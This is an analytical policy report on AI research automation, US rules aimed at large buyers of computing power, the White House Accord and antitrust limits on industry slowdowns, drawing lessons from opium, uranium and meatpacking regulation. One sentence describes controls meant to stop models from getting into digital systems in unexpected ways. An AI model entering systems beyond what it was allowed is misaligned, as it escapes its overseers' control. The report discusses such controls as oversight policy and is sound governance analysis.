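Researchers' threat to leave gives them less leverage if AI can do their work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

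In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7.

Other estimates are far higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labor this would take. Because computing power also drives progress, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In a simple model where experiments and labor matter equally, the labor required grows with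 the square of that speedup, to roughly four to nine times as much. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times.

The speed-up used in that calculation is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Because the model squares the speed-up, a small error in the estimate makes a large difference to the result.

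METR's controlled trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a smaller number for a narrower question. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model to the next on a single task with a clear goal, so it leaves out whatever the older model had already added.

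How much AI agents weaken the staff's leverage depends more on whether the agents still need people than on how much they speed up research. In Cotra's simple model, progress on methods varies with the square root of labor. Suppose that agents make research labor ten times as productive at a lab with 100 people. If the agents only help the researchers they work with, losing 20 people removes a fifth of all labor and slows progress by about 11 percent, the same as without agents. If the agents can work alone, they add the equivalent of 900 people, so losing 20 people removes 2 percent of the labor and slows progress by about 1 percent.

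In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was closer to the first of these cases. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Staff interviewed for the November figures complained about the agents' research judgment, but one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas. Agents are finishing a rising share of tasks unaided, which suggests a move toward the case in which resignations hardly matter.

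For now, the people who direct the agents may be more valuable to their employers than ever, and more able to bargain. Those whose work the agents can already do may be less valuable and less able to bargain, but they are also potential witnesses. Outsiders who want to know what happened inside a developer will depend heavily on its staff. METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees for its assessment. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

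Some of the information a regulator loses in the labor market would reappear in data on computing use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A developer's computing records could show how much of its capacity went to automated research. A regulator could also ask for the agents' logs, but there might be no researcher who had followed the work from start to finish and could explain them.

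## Government measures aimed at large buyers of computing power

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US government drew up three sets of binding requirements for large buyers of computing power. None operated for long, if at all, so there is little direct evidence of how well such rules work. The government now relies mainly on voluntary commitments, most of them from AI developers.

| Measure | Companies covered | Duty | Enforcement | Outcome |
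|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reports, October 2023 | Owners of very large clusters | Report each cluster's location and computing power | Fines or prison under a defense law | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Customer identification proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Civil or criminal penalties | Still a draft when Trump revoked one of the two orders behind it |
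| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters and foreign buyers of AI chips | Stay within caps, or meet security conditions for easier access | Loss of approved status, export-control penalties | Commerce dropped it two days before companies had to comply |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls, board reviews | None | First deadline is December 31, 2026 |

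### Fifteen companies at most

The requirement to report large computing clusters came closest to a duty that fell only on buyers. President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports from anyone who acquired a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s. When the Commerce Department drafted a permanent version in September 2024, it estimated that no more than 15 companies would pass that threshold or a similar one for training large models. A small office could read 15 reports every quarter, so on this point the estimate supports working through large buyers.

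But the rule had weaknesses. It counted each data center separately, so a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites had nothing to report. The maximum fine under the defense law was $10,000, a quarter of the price of one H100, although anyone who deliberately broke the rule could also go to prison for up to a year.

### Reports on foreign customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed two main duties for US cloud companies in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and tell the department when they knew that a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping hackers. Each report would have included at least the customer's name and the existence of the training run, and Commerce would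 have decided which models counted as large.

The proposal also covered resellers, which rent chips and then rent them out again. US cloud companies would have to make foreign resellers check their own customers and report the same kinds of training run, and would have to cut off any reseller that refused to report. After an investigation, Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts for a particular foreign customer or for customers in a particular country.

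The draft had no minimum size, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini expected it to cover a fairly narrow group, such as the hyperscale clouds and certain data center operators. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* says those companies would also have to judge for themselves whether a customer might be training a model of the relevant kind. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* explains that violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

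The identity checks could be expensive even with few cloud companies, because each company may have a very large number of foreign accounts. If a provider had a million of them and each check cost $5, it would spend $5 million, almost all of it on customers who will never train a large model. The training reports would be easier to produce, because a provider's sales staff would know every customer who spends the roughly $140 million that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs. Commerce could have had most of the benefit for AI oversight from the training reports alone, but the identity checks were also meant to catch hackers who rent ordinary servers.

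Companies had complained about the cost of identity checks since 2021, when the Commerce Department first asked for comments on them. Some respondents also doubted that the checks would stop skilled hackers, and others warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies outside the United States. The department responded by adjusting the standards to each provider's size and risk, and by letting providers with good programs against abuse apply for an exemption from the checks.

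More fundamentally, the reports covered only foreigners, because the legal authority for them came from laws on foreign threats and national emergencies. An American developer could have rented 100,000 chips without its cloud company reporting anything. The cluster reports would have filled part of this gap.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026), which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks came from an older order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce could in principle still adopt them.

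### The tiers and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, but relaxed that requirement for favored countries and buyers. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, describes country tiers combined with "validated end-user" programs, which let approved companies import chips more easily in return for security and reporting safeguards.

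| Destination | Buyers without approved status | Approved buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partner countries, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No cap | No cap for each country |
| Most other countries, such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, shared by all such buyers | For companies from the US or a partner country, 7% of their worldwide AI computing power in any one country and 25% in all of them. For local companies, up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 |
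| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Almost no exports | Almost no exports |

American companies with approved status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Buyers in the middle tier who ordered fewer than about 1,700 H100s a year needed no license, and their orders didn't count toward their country's cap.

The rule relied on buyer concentration. Once Commerce had approved Microsoft, for example, Microsoft could have built data centers in dozens of countries without a separate license for each shipment. Commerce would have inspected one company's security and reports, and left the company to monitor its own sites.

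### Whether the rule favored hyperscalers

A cap set as a percentage lets a large company place more chips than a small one. Based on ownership estimates for the end of 2025, Microsoft could have placed about 245,000 H100-equivalents in a single middle-tier country, almost five times the allowance shared by all unapproved buyers there. CoreWeave could have placed about 60,000. An approved company with 20,000 chips worldwide could have placed only 1,400, fewer than it could have ordered each year as an unapproved small buyer.

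Local companies with approved status had a higher ceiling than Microsoft, whatever their size. The rule was hardest on medium-sized cloud companies in the middle tier that wanted more than 1,700 chips a year but couldn't meet the security conditions. Many of their customers would probably have turned to an American hyperscaler. The rule didn't cap purchases inside the United States, so it gave large American buyers little new protection from American startups.

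An Oracle executive attacked the rule before publication, and in February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to loosen the limits on the middle tier. These objections are limited evidence that the rule didn't benefit hyperscalers, because a rule can shrink a company's foreign market and still help it gain ground on rivals. On balance, the rule favored hyperscalers over smaller foreign clouds but limited where the hyperscalers could expand.

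The predicted effects of the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule cannot be checked against what happened, because the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule. Companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Commerce told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

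### What came afterwards

No successor with the same worldwide caps seems to exist. The Commerce Department has instead approved some large foreign buyers one at a time. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Measured by peak speed, each company's limit is about 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is above the old shared cap for a whole country but far below the ceiling for an approved local company.

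Buyers still get access in exchange for security, but they now have to negotiate for it. With a published rule, a small company can at least see what it would have to do to qualify. Negotiation probably favors companies whose governments can get a meeting in Washington. The administration has also made exports a goal in themselves. At a February 2026 summit in India, its delegation promoted American AI to allies and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

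In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet.

Within the United States, federal oversight has moved from buyers to developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential, and in September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it.

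Under these arrangements, the government can test a model only after its developer submits it. Without records from cloud companies or chip owners, the government has no independent way to detect a large model that its developer has not disclosed.

California's frontier AI law is binding and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that only buys chips and rents them out has no frontier-developer duties under the law.

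### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's findings.

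The Accord is not really aimed at buyers. Epoch AI estimates that three of the signers, Google, Meta and SpaceX, owned about 39 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, none of which signed, owned about as much. Two other signers, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly rent their chips, and Nvidia mainly sells them. Every signer except Nvidia trains frontier models, and the signers include all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates of chip use.

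*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch at which the executives agreed on the Accord. But the cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic have promised nothing under the Accord about what they rent out or to whom. The signers haven't promised to report their chip purchases or customers either. Nvidia could offer its delivery records, which would be useful to a regulator, but under the published commitments it promises only the same kind of internal controls as the other signers.

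The original text had no dates, but after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form safety teams, hire auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing.

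These commitments are all voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission, but a weak audit would meet the wording of the promise. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may hope for more work from it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

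The speed of the agreement supports the view that concentration makes oversight practical. Six signatures covered the leading American developers, and a task force could settle the deadlines with all of them in one meeting. But that small number also made it easy for the companies to shape the terms. Semafor and Politico reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. This is a clear recent example of the conditions that critics associate with regulatory capture. The Accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

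### The slowdown lawsuit

Companies that act together to go further than the Accord may break antitrust law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between the companies, or at least issued "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators. Altman then said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin.

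Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the country. They are asking for an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the subscribers' losses.

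According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance. It uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. OpenAI's policy chief had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret minutes.

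The obvious weak point is whether this amounts to an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without binding themselves to anything, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, which raises no problem if it made that decision alone.

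### Why a joint pause is legally risky

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", so a court condemns them without considering their purpose. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a joint pause in AI development could be illegal per se, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

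Felstead compares several versions of a plan in which a model that fails a safety test leads other developers to pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk but also little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal contract to pause carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend legally, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

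To hold, a pause needs notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and those features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A safety defense might not work even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test this in court. If 50 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a court finds that a one-year pause cost them 5 percent of that, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after trebling.

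Other forms of cooperation are safer. An earlier Lawfare article suggests that developers could design safety tests together and try to break each other's models, since they would still compete on everything else.

### The argument over a waiver

Several people outside the companies have opposed a broad exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Felstead also rejects a general exemption, but wants a narrow legal route for safety cooperation and thinks new guidelines from regulators would help.

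Agency guidance could provide much of what Amodei asked for. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already reviewing their advice on collaboration between competitors, and they could say which safety agreements they would judge under the rule of reason. But their guidance wouldn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Only Congress could remove the remaining legal risk, and a statutory waiver would have to exclude agreements on prices, purchasing and hiring.

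### Agreements among buyers

The subscribers' suit treats the companies as sellers of chatbots. Large buyers face a separate legal risk if they act together. In 1948, the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners broke the law by agreeing on the price they would pay farmers for beets. An agreement among cloud companies on what to pay for chips would therefore be just as hard to defend.

Antitrust law is less clear about safety conditions, but *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) involved a similar arrangement. A trade association tested gas burners for safety, and its members, including gas companies, refused to supply gas for burners it hadn't approved. A manufacturer alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court held that these allegations were enough for an antitrust claim. If the large cloud companies agreed among themselves to refuse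 computing power to any developer that failed their audit, a rejected developer could make a similar argument, especially if some of those companies sold competing models.

Buyers that want a common safety standard would be wise to agree on as little else as possible. Suppose five developers all require their data contractors to pass an annual audit. If a contractor earns $10 million a year from them and pays $200,000 for the audit, the effect is a 2 percent cut in what they pay it. Competition may return some of that money if each developer can still raise its price to keep a good contractor. But if the five also agree that contractors must bear the cost, they have fixed part of the price.

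A joint decision to slow down by buying less is even harder to distinguish from a cartel. In the first section's example, five competing buyers took 37.5 units at a price of 28.75, and colluding buyers took 30 at 25. Five buyers who cut their orders to 30 purely for safety would get the same lower price, gaining 56 while their suppliers lost about 127. A court that saw only the orders and prices couldn't tell which motive the buyers had, and they might have both. Nvidia could resist the lower price better than the suppliers in the example, but smaller suppliers could not.

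### When the government imposes the duty

If a law required every large cloud company to refuse developers that fail an audit, the companies wouldn't be conspiring by complying. Felstead argues that a statutory duty to stop development at a dangerous level of capability would largely remove the antitrust problem for the same reason. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust law, and the subscribers don't object to that in their suit. Amodei has also moved in this direction, proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

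Official encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices with the knowledge of federal officials, because Congress had not authorized the arrangement. The president's signature on the Accord therefore gives the six companies no immunity. They probably don't need immunity for what they have promised so far, since hiring an auditor doesn't stop a company from competing. They might need it if they agreed on a shared standard that delayed everyone's models.

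A legal duty can still produce some of the effects of a cartel. If a government capped chip purchases at 30 units in the same example, the price would fall just as it did when the buyers colluded, and the buyers would keep the savings unless the government charged them for the right to buy. Reporting duties carry a smaller risk of this kind. If a regulator published each company's chip orders every quarter, large buyers could see who was bidding for more and might find it easier to coordinate on buying less, so company-level figures should stay confidential.

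## What happened when other trades were controlled through their buyers

No US rule aimed at large buyers of AI chips lasted long enough to show whether it worked, but governments have much longer experience with other trades. The Indian government buys all the opium its farmers legally produce, the US government was for years the only legal buyer of American uranium, and a few companies under federal supervision buy most American cattle.

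### A state agency that buys the whole crop

Article 23 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) requires a country that permits opium farming to put the crop under a state agency. The agency licenses farmers and sets how much land each may plant. Farmers must deliver everything they harvest, and the agency must buy it and take physical possession within four months of the end of the harvest. Only the agency may import, export or trade opium wholesale. It also holds all the stocks except those of drug manufacturers.

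India produced 98.4 percent of the world's legal opium in 2017, according to SPRF's *Opioids in India*. Its system long predates the treaty, and Windle (2012) traces it to a 1799 regulation that set up a state opium agency with licenses, fixed prices and compulsory delivery. The state became the sole buyer to raise revenue for the East India Company, which then ruled much of India, long before anyone used that position to keep opium off the illegal market.

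In *India* (2009), Paoli, Greenfield and colleagues examined how well the modern system prevents diversion, the illegal sale of opium from licensed farms. The Central Bureau of Narcotics can weigh only the opium that farmers deliver, not all they produce, so it sets a minimum yield per hectare each year. A farmer who delivers less can't get a license for the next season.

In 2006, the minimum was 54 kilograms per hectare in two of the three opium-growing states. A farmer there with a fifth of a hectare who harvested 70 kilograms per hectare would produce 14 kilograms and have to deliver 10.8, earning about $346 at that year's official price of $32 a kilogram. The other 3.2 kilograms would earn about $342 on the illegal market, even at the lowest price that informants reported for 2000 to 2004. The bureau could raise the minimum to 70, but honest farmers with poor soil or bad weather would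 then lose their licenses.

The bureau licensed between 72,000 and 160,000 farmers a year from 1996 to 2006. About 800 officials measured the fields, but for a month or two before the harvest, enforcement relied on elected village headmen. The headmen also recorded each farmer's daily yield and could certify that a crop had failed. Several people told the researchers that headmen did so falsely for a fee. To make the headmen more loyal, the government raised their commission from 1.5 to 10 percent of the opium's official price. At 10 percent, a headman earned $35 on a crop officially priced at $350. The farmer could sell the same crop illegally for at least $1,200, so he could easily offer the headman more than $35.

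### How much opium leaks out

Paoli and colleagues estimate that farmers diverted roughly 200 to 300 tons a year until 2004, which would make India the third-largest illegal producer after Afghanistan and Burma. They averaged the results of two rough methods. One assumes that diversion equals 30 percent of official production, a rate from the US State Department, which gave no basis for it. The other assumes that farmers secretly harvested all the licensed land they reported as unharvested and sold the crop. The last column below recalculates the average using 10 percent instead of 30 percent.

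| Harvest year | 30% of official production (tons) | Unharvested land (tons) | Average | Average using 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 78 | 531 | 304 | 278 |
| 2000 | 398 | 132 | 265 | 132 |
| 2004 | 254 | 116 | 185 | 100 |
| 2006 | 100 | 13 | 56 | 23 |

The two methods give very different results, and drought and disease do destroy some crops. Even at the lower rate, the average for 1996 to 2005 is about 150 tons a year, more than the 113 tons that Laos, the next-largest illegal producer, averaged over the same years. The exact amount is very uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that the leak was large.

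The apparent fall after 2004 may reflect tighter controls. The bureau began checking fields by satellite in 2003, and it roughly doubled the minimum yield between the early 1980s and 2006. It also licensed much less land. Licensing less land doesn't always help, because a farmer who can sell less to the state has more reason to sell illegally. When the bureau cut the licensed area by almost a quarter in 2001, the area reported as unharvested more than doubled.

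Another approach is to buy the crop in a form that is harder to steal. France and Australia process poppy straw, the dried plant, in factories, and their farmers never collect the gum that Indian farmers scrape from cut pods. India has moved partly in this direction. Under its 2025–26 policy, straw farmers who delivered less than 800 kilograms per hectare the year before lose their licenses for the season, according to Vikaspedia's *Annual Licensing Policy for Cultivation of Opium Poppy*. Those who reached 900 kilograms may switch back to gum as a reward, even though gum is easier to divert.

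The farmers have had surprisingly strong bargaining power with their only legal buyer. In the early 1990s the bureau wanted to raise the minimum yield from 34 to 38 kilograms, but settled for 37 after 14 members of parliament sided with the farmers. In late 1997, 30,000 farmers gave up their licenses in protest. The bureau issued 26,000 new ones in three days, but two-thirds of the licensed land went unharvested. The next year the bureau lowered the minimum to 30 kilograms. The farmers could hold out partly because illegal buyers paid five to ten times as much.

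Large landowners gained too. The law limits each license to a fifth of a hectare, but powerful landowners often get around this by holding licenses in the names of relatives or poor farmers, and headmen find it hard to enforce rules against them. The limit spreads the income among many families but leaves the bureau with far more fields to watch.

### A buyer that set the price but not the safety rules

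At the end of 1946, only 55 men worked in the 15 mines producing uranium and vanadium on the Colorado Plateau. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons production, needed much more uranium and created an industry to supply it. The AEC guaranteed ore prices, ran its own buying stations and paid miners allowances for hauling ore (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982, *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts*). Its purchases grew from about 650,000 pounds of uranium oxide in 1950 to more than 30 million in 1959. Producers couldn't legally sell to private customers until May 1958, and they made no such sales until 1966.

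The AEC's influence extended beyond the companies it paid directly. Most ore went to private mills, which sold a concentrate to the AEC. Until 1962, the AEC used its contracts with those mills to require that they pay miners at least its own guaranteed price. It could presumably have used the same contracts to require fresh air in the mines.

*The Uranium Miners*, a chapter by ACHRE, the federal committee that investigated Cold War radiation experiments, reports that in 1948 the New York office of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made its suppliers of beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, meet exposure limits. Nobody developed beryllium disease after the limits took effect. The same office recommended health requirements for uranium mines. Officials at headquarters replied that the law gave the AEC no authority over mine safety, and the AEC moved uranium buying from New York to Washington.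 The New York office's director and many of its staff resigned over the move, according to Merril Eisenbud, who had helped set up the office's safety laboratory.

Beryllium disease appeared quickly and made the newspapers. Lung cancer takes ten years or more to develop, but the AEC had early warning of it. Radon, a radioactive gas, collects in uranium mines, and researchers already knew that many miners in central Europe had died of lung cancer. In 1951 two American scientists showed that radon's decay products stick to dust and stay in the lungs, which raised the estimated dose 76-fold. Public Health Service tests found that ventilation worked and was relatively cheap.

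In January 1956 an AEC official told the agency's medical advisers that the tentative decision was to "sit tight" and let the states act. Eisenbud objected that if the price of uranium didn't cover ventilation, "we will have to change the price." If ventilation had added 5 percent to the AEC's later standard price of $8 a pound, 30 million pounds a year would have cost an extra $12 million.

Small mines were the harder problem. In 1958 the surgeon general wrote that about 1,500 men worked in poorly controlled conditions in some 300 mines, most of them older and smaller. With about five men per mine, a fan and ducts would have cost a lot per worker. A Colorado official reportedly said in 1960 that one proposed limit would force 98 percent of mines to suspend work. A strict rule without help for small mines would have favored the large ones, but the AEC could have paid small mines an allowance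 for ventilation, as it did for hauling.

The AEC did use its power as a landlord. In 1959 it arranged inspections of the mines on land it leased to mining companies, wrote safety terms into the leases and closed sections that failed. Radon levels there improved dramatically within ten months. There is also evidence about its power as a buyer. In *Begay v. United States* (Copple, 1984), a federal court in Arizona found that the AEC had developed very effective radiation controls in mines owned by the mills it bought from.

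Radon limits came later for independent mines. In 1967 the Labor Department used a 1936 law on government contracts to set the first enforceable federal limit for mines supplying the government.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

The Public Health Service began studying the health of uranium miners in 1950. To get into private mines, it promised the owners that it wouldn't warn individual miners about the danger. Researchers got the data that later proved the harm, but the miners kept working without a clear warning. A regulator that needs companies' consent to access their data centers or staff could face similar demands for silence.

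By 1990, 410 of about 4,100 miners in the study had died of lung cancer, when about 75 such deaths were expected. Schubauer-Berigan, Bertke and colleagues (2025), in *Updated cancer mortality among uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau*, followed the group through 2016 and counted 695 lung cancer deaths, 4.55 times the rate for men in the region. That implies more than 540 deaths beyond the roughly 153 expected. *Mortality among Navajo uranium miners* (1995) found 3.3 times the expected number of lung cancer deaths among 757 Navajo members of the group between 1960 and 1990.

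Many of the miners smoked, which added to their risk. But radon exposure was unrelated to smoking in this group, and the death rate rose with exposure, reaching nearly ten times the regional rate among the most exposed miners. Radon therefore caused a large share of the deaths. The figures don't show how many lives a ventilation clause would have saved, because some mines would have broken the rule and some miners had worked underground before the AEC began buying.

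Navajo miners and their families sued the government and lost. US law allows some negligence suits against the government but exempts decisions that involve policy judgment, and Judge Copple held that leaving mine safety to the states was such a decision. He wrote that the tragedy "cries for redress" and that Congress should provide it. Judge Anderson's 1985 appeal opinion in *Begay v. United States* upheld the dismissal. In *Barnson v. U.S.*, a similar case in Utah, the trial court ruled that the AEC had no mandatory duty to regulate safety in uranium mines. In 1990, Congress created a compensation program that paid $100,000 to miners who could prove enough exposure, but many Navajo families lacked the records to do so.

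These rulings concern whether the miners could sue. They don't settle whether the AEC could have made ventilation a condition of buying, and the federal committee found "no credible barriers" to federal action. Judge Copple also understated the AEC's contact with mines. He wrote that the agency bought only concentrate from mills, but Albrethsen and McGinley list ore-buying stations in five states.

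The AEC's purchasing decisions also affected who could stay in business. On November 24, 1958, after supply had outgrown its needs, the AEC announced that from 1962 to 1966 it would buy only from ore reserves that companies had developed before that day. Companies with older reserves kept a guaranteed customer, but anyone who found new ore could sell it only if a private market developed.

### A century of supervising meatpackers

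The US government supervises the private companies that buy most cattle, but has never been the main buyer itself. In a 1919 report, the Federal Trade Commission accused the large meatpackers of manipulating prices and crushing competitors, and recommended that the government own the stockyards where farmers sold their animals, according to Farm Action (2022), a campaign group. Congress chose supervision instead and passed the Packers and Stockyards Act in 1921.

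The act bars packers from treating the farmers who sell to them in unfair, deceptive or unjustly discriminatory ways, and from agreeing with each other to manipulate prices or divide up the supply of animals. Packers must keep full records of their transactions. Later amendments require them to pay promptly, and the larger ones to post a bond in case they fail. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) can inspect the records, hold hearings, order a packer to stop a practice and impose fines.

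USDA says the meat supply chain has been comprehensively overseen for longer than any other part of the food industry. But Equitable Growth (2022), a research organization that favors stronger competition policy, concluded that the Packers and Stockyards Act now does little to prevent the abuses it was meant to stop. One reason is that several federal appeals courts require farmers who sue under the act to show harm to competition in the whole market, which a rancher treated unfairly by a packer may be unable to prove.

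The act didn't prevent concentration either. The four largest packers bought 25 percent of steers and heifers in 1977, according to Senate testimony by Larew, head of the National Farmers Union. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Concentration in U.S. Meatpacking Industry and How It Affects Competition* puts the share at 36 percent in 1980 and 81 percent by 1995. The Cattle Range's 2024 reprint of the department's analysis, *Concentration in U.S. Meatpacking Industry and How It Affects Cattle Prices*, puts the current share at 85 percent.

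If the four companies were equal in size, a combined share of 85 percent would give an HHI of at least 1,806, and any inequality between them would make it higher. Beef packing is therefore more concentrated than ownership of AI computing power, where the index is about 1,300. The national figure understates the concentration ranchers face, because hauling cattle is expensive and most ranchers have only two to four buyers within reach.

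The act is unlikely to have caused this concentration, because it had been in force for 56 years when the four-firm share was still 25 percent. USDA's researchers attribute much of the rise to larger plants. The average beef plant owned by a top-four company handled 417,000 animals in 1980 and more than a million in 2002. The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust Enforcement in the Meatpacking Industry* reports that industry groups argue stricter rules under the act would raise compliance costs. Higher costs might favor large packers in the future, but larger plants seem to have contributed far more to concentration so far.

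Economists disagreed for decades about whether concentration hurt ranchers. Most studies of the 1980s and 1990s found only limited evidence that it lowered livestock prices. Larger plants could process each animal more cheaply, so packers could gain without paying ranchers less. More recent evidence points to weaker competition and lower cattle prices. The gap between the price of cattle and the price of wholesale beef has risen sharply, and packing plants no longer have much spare capacity.

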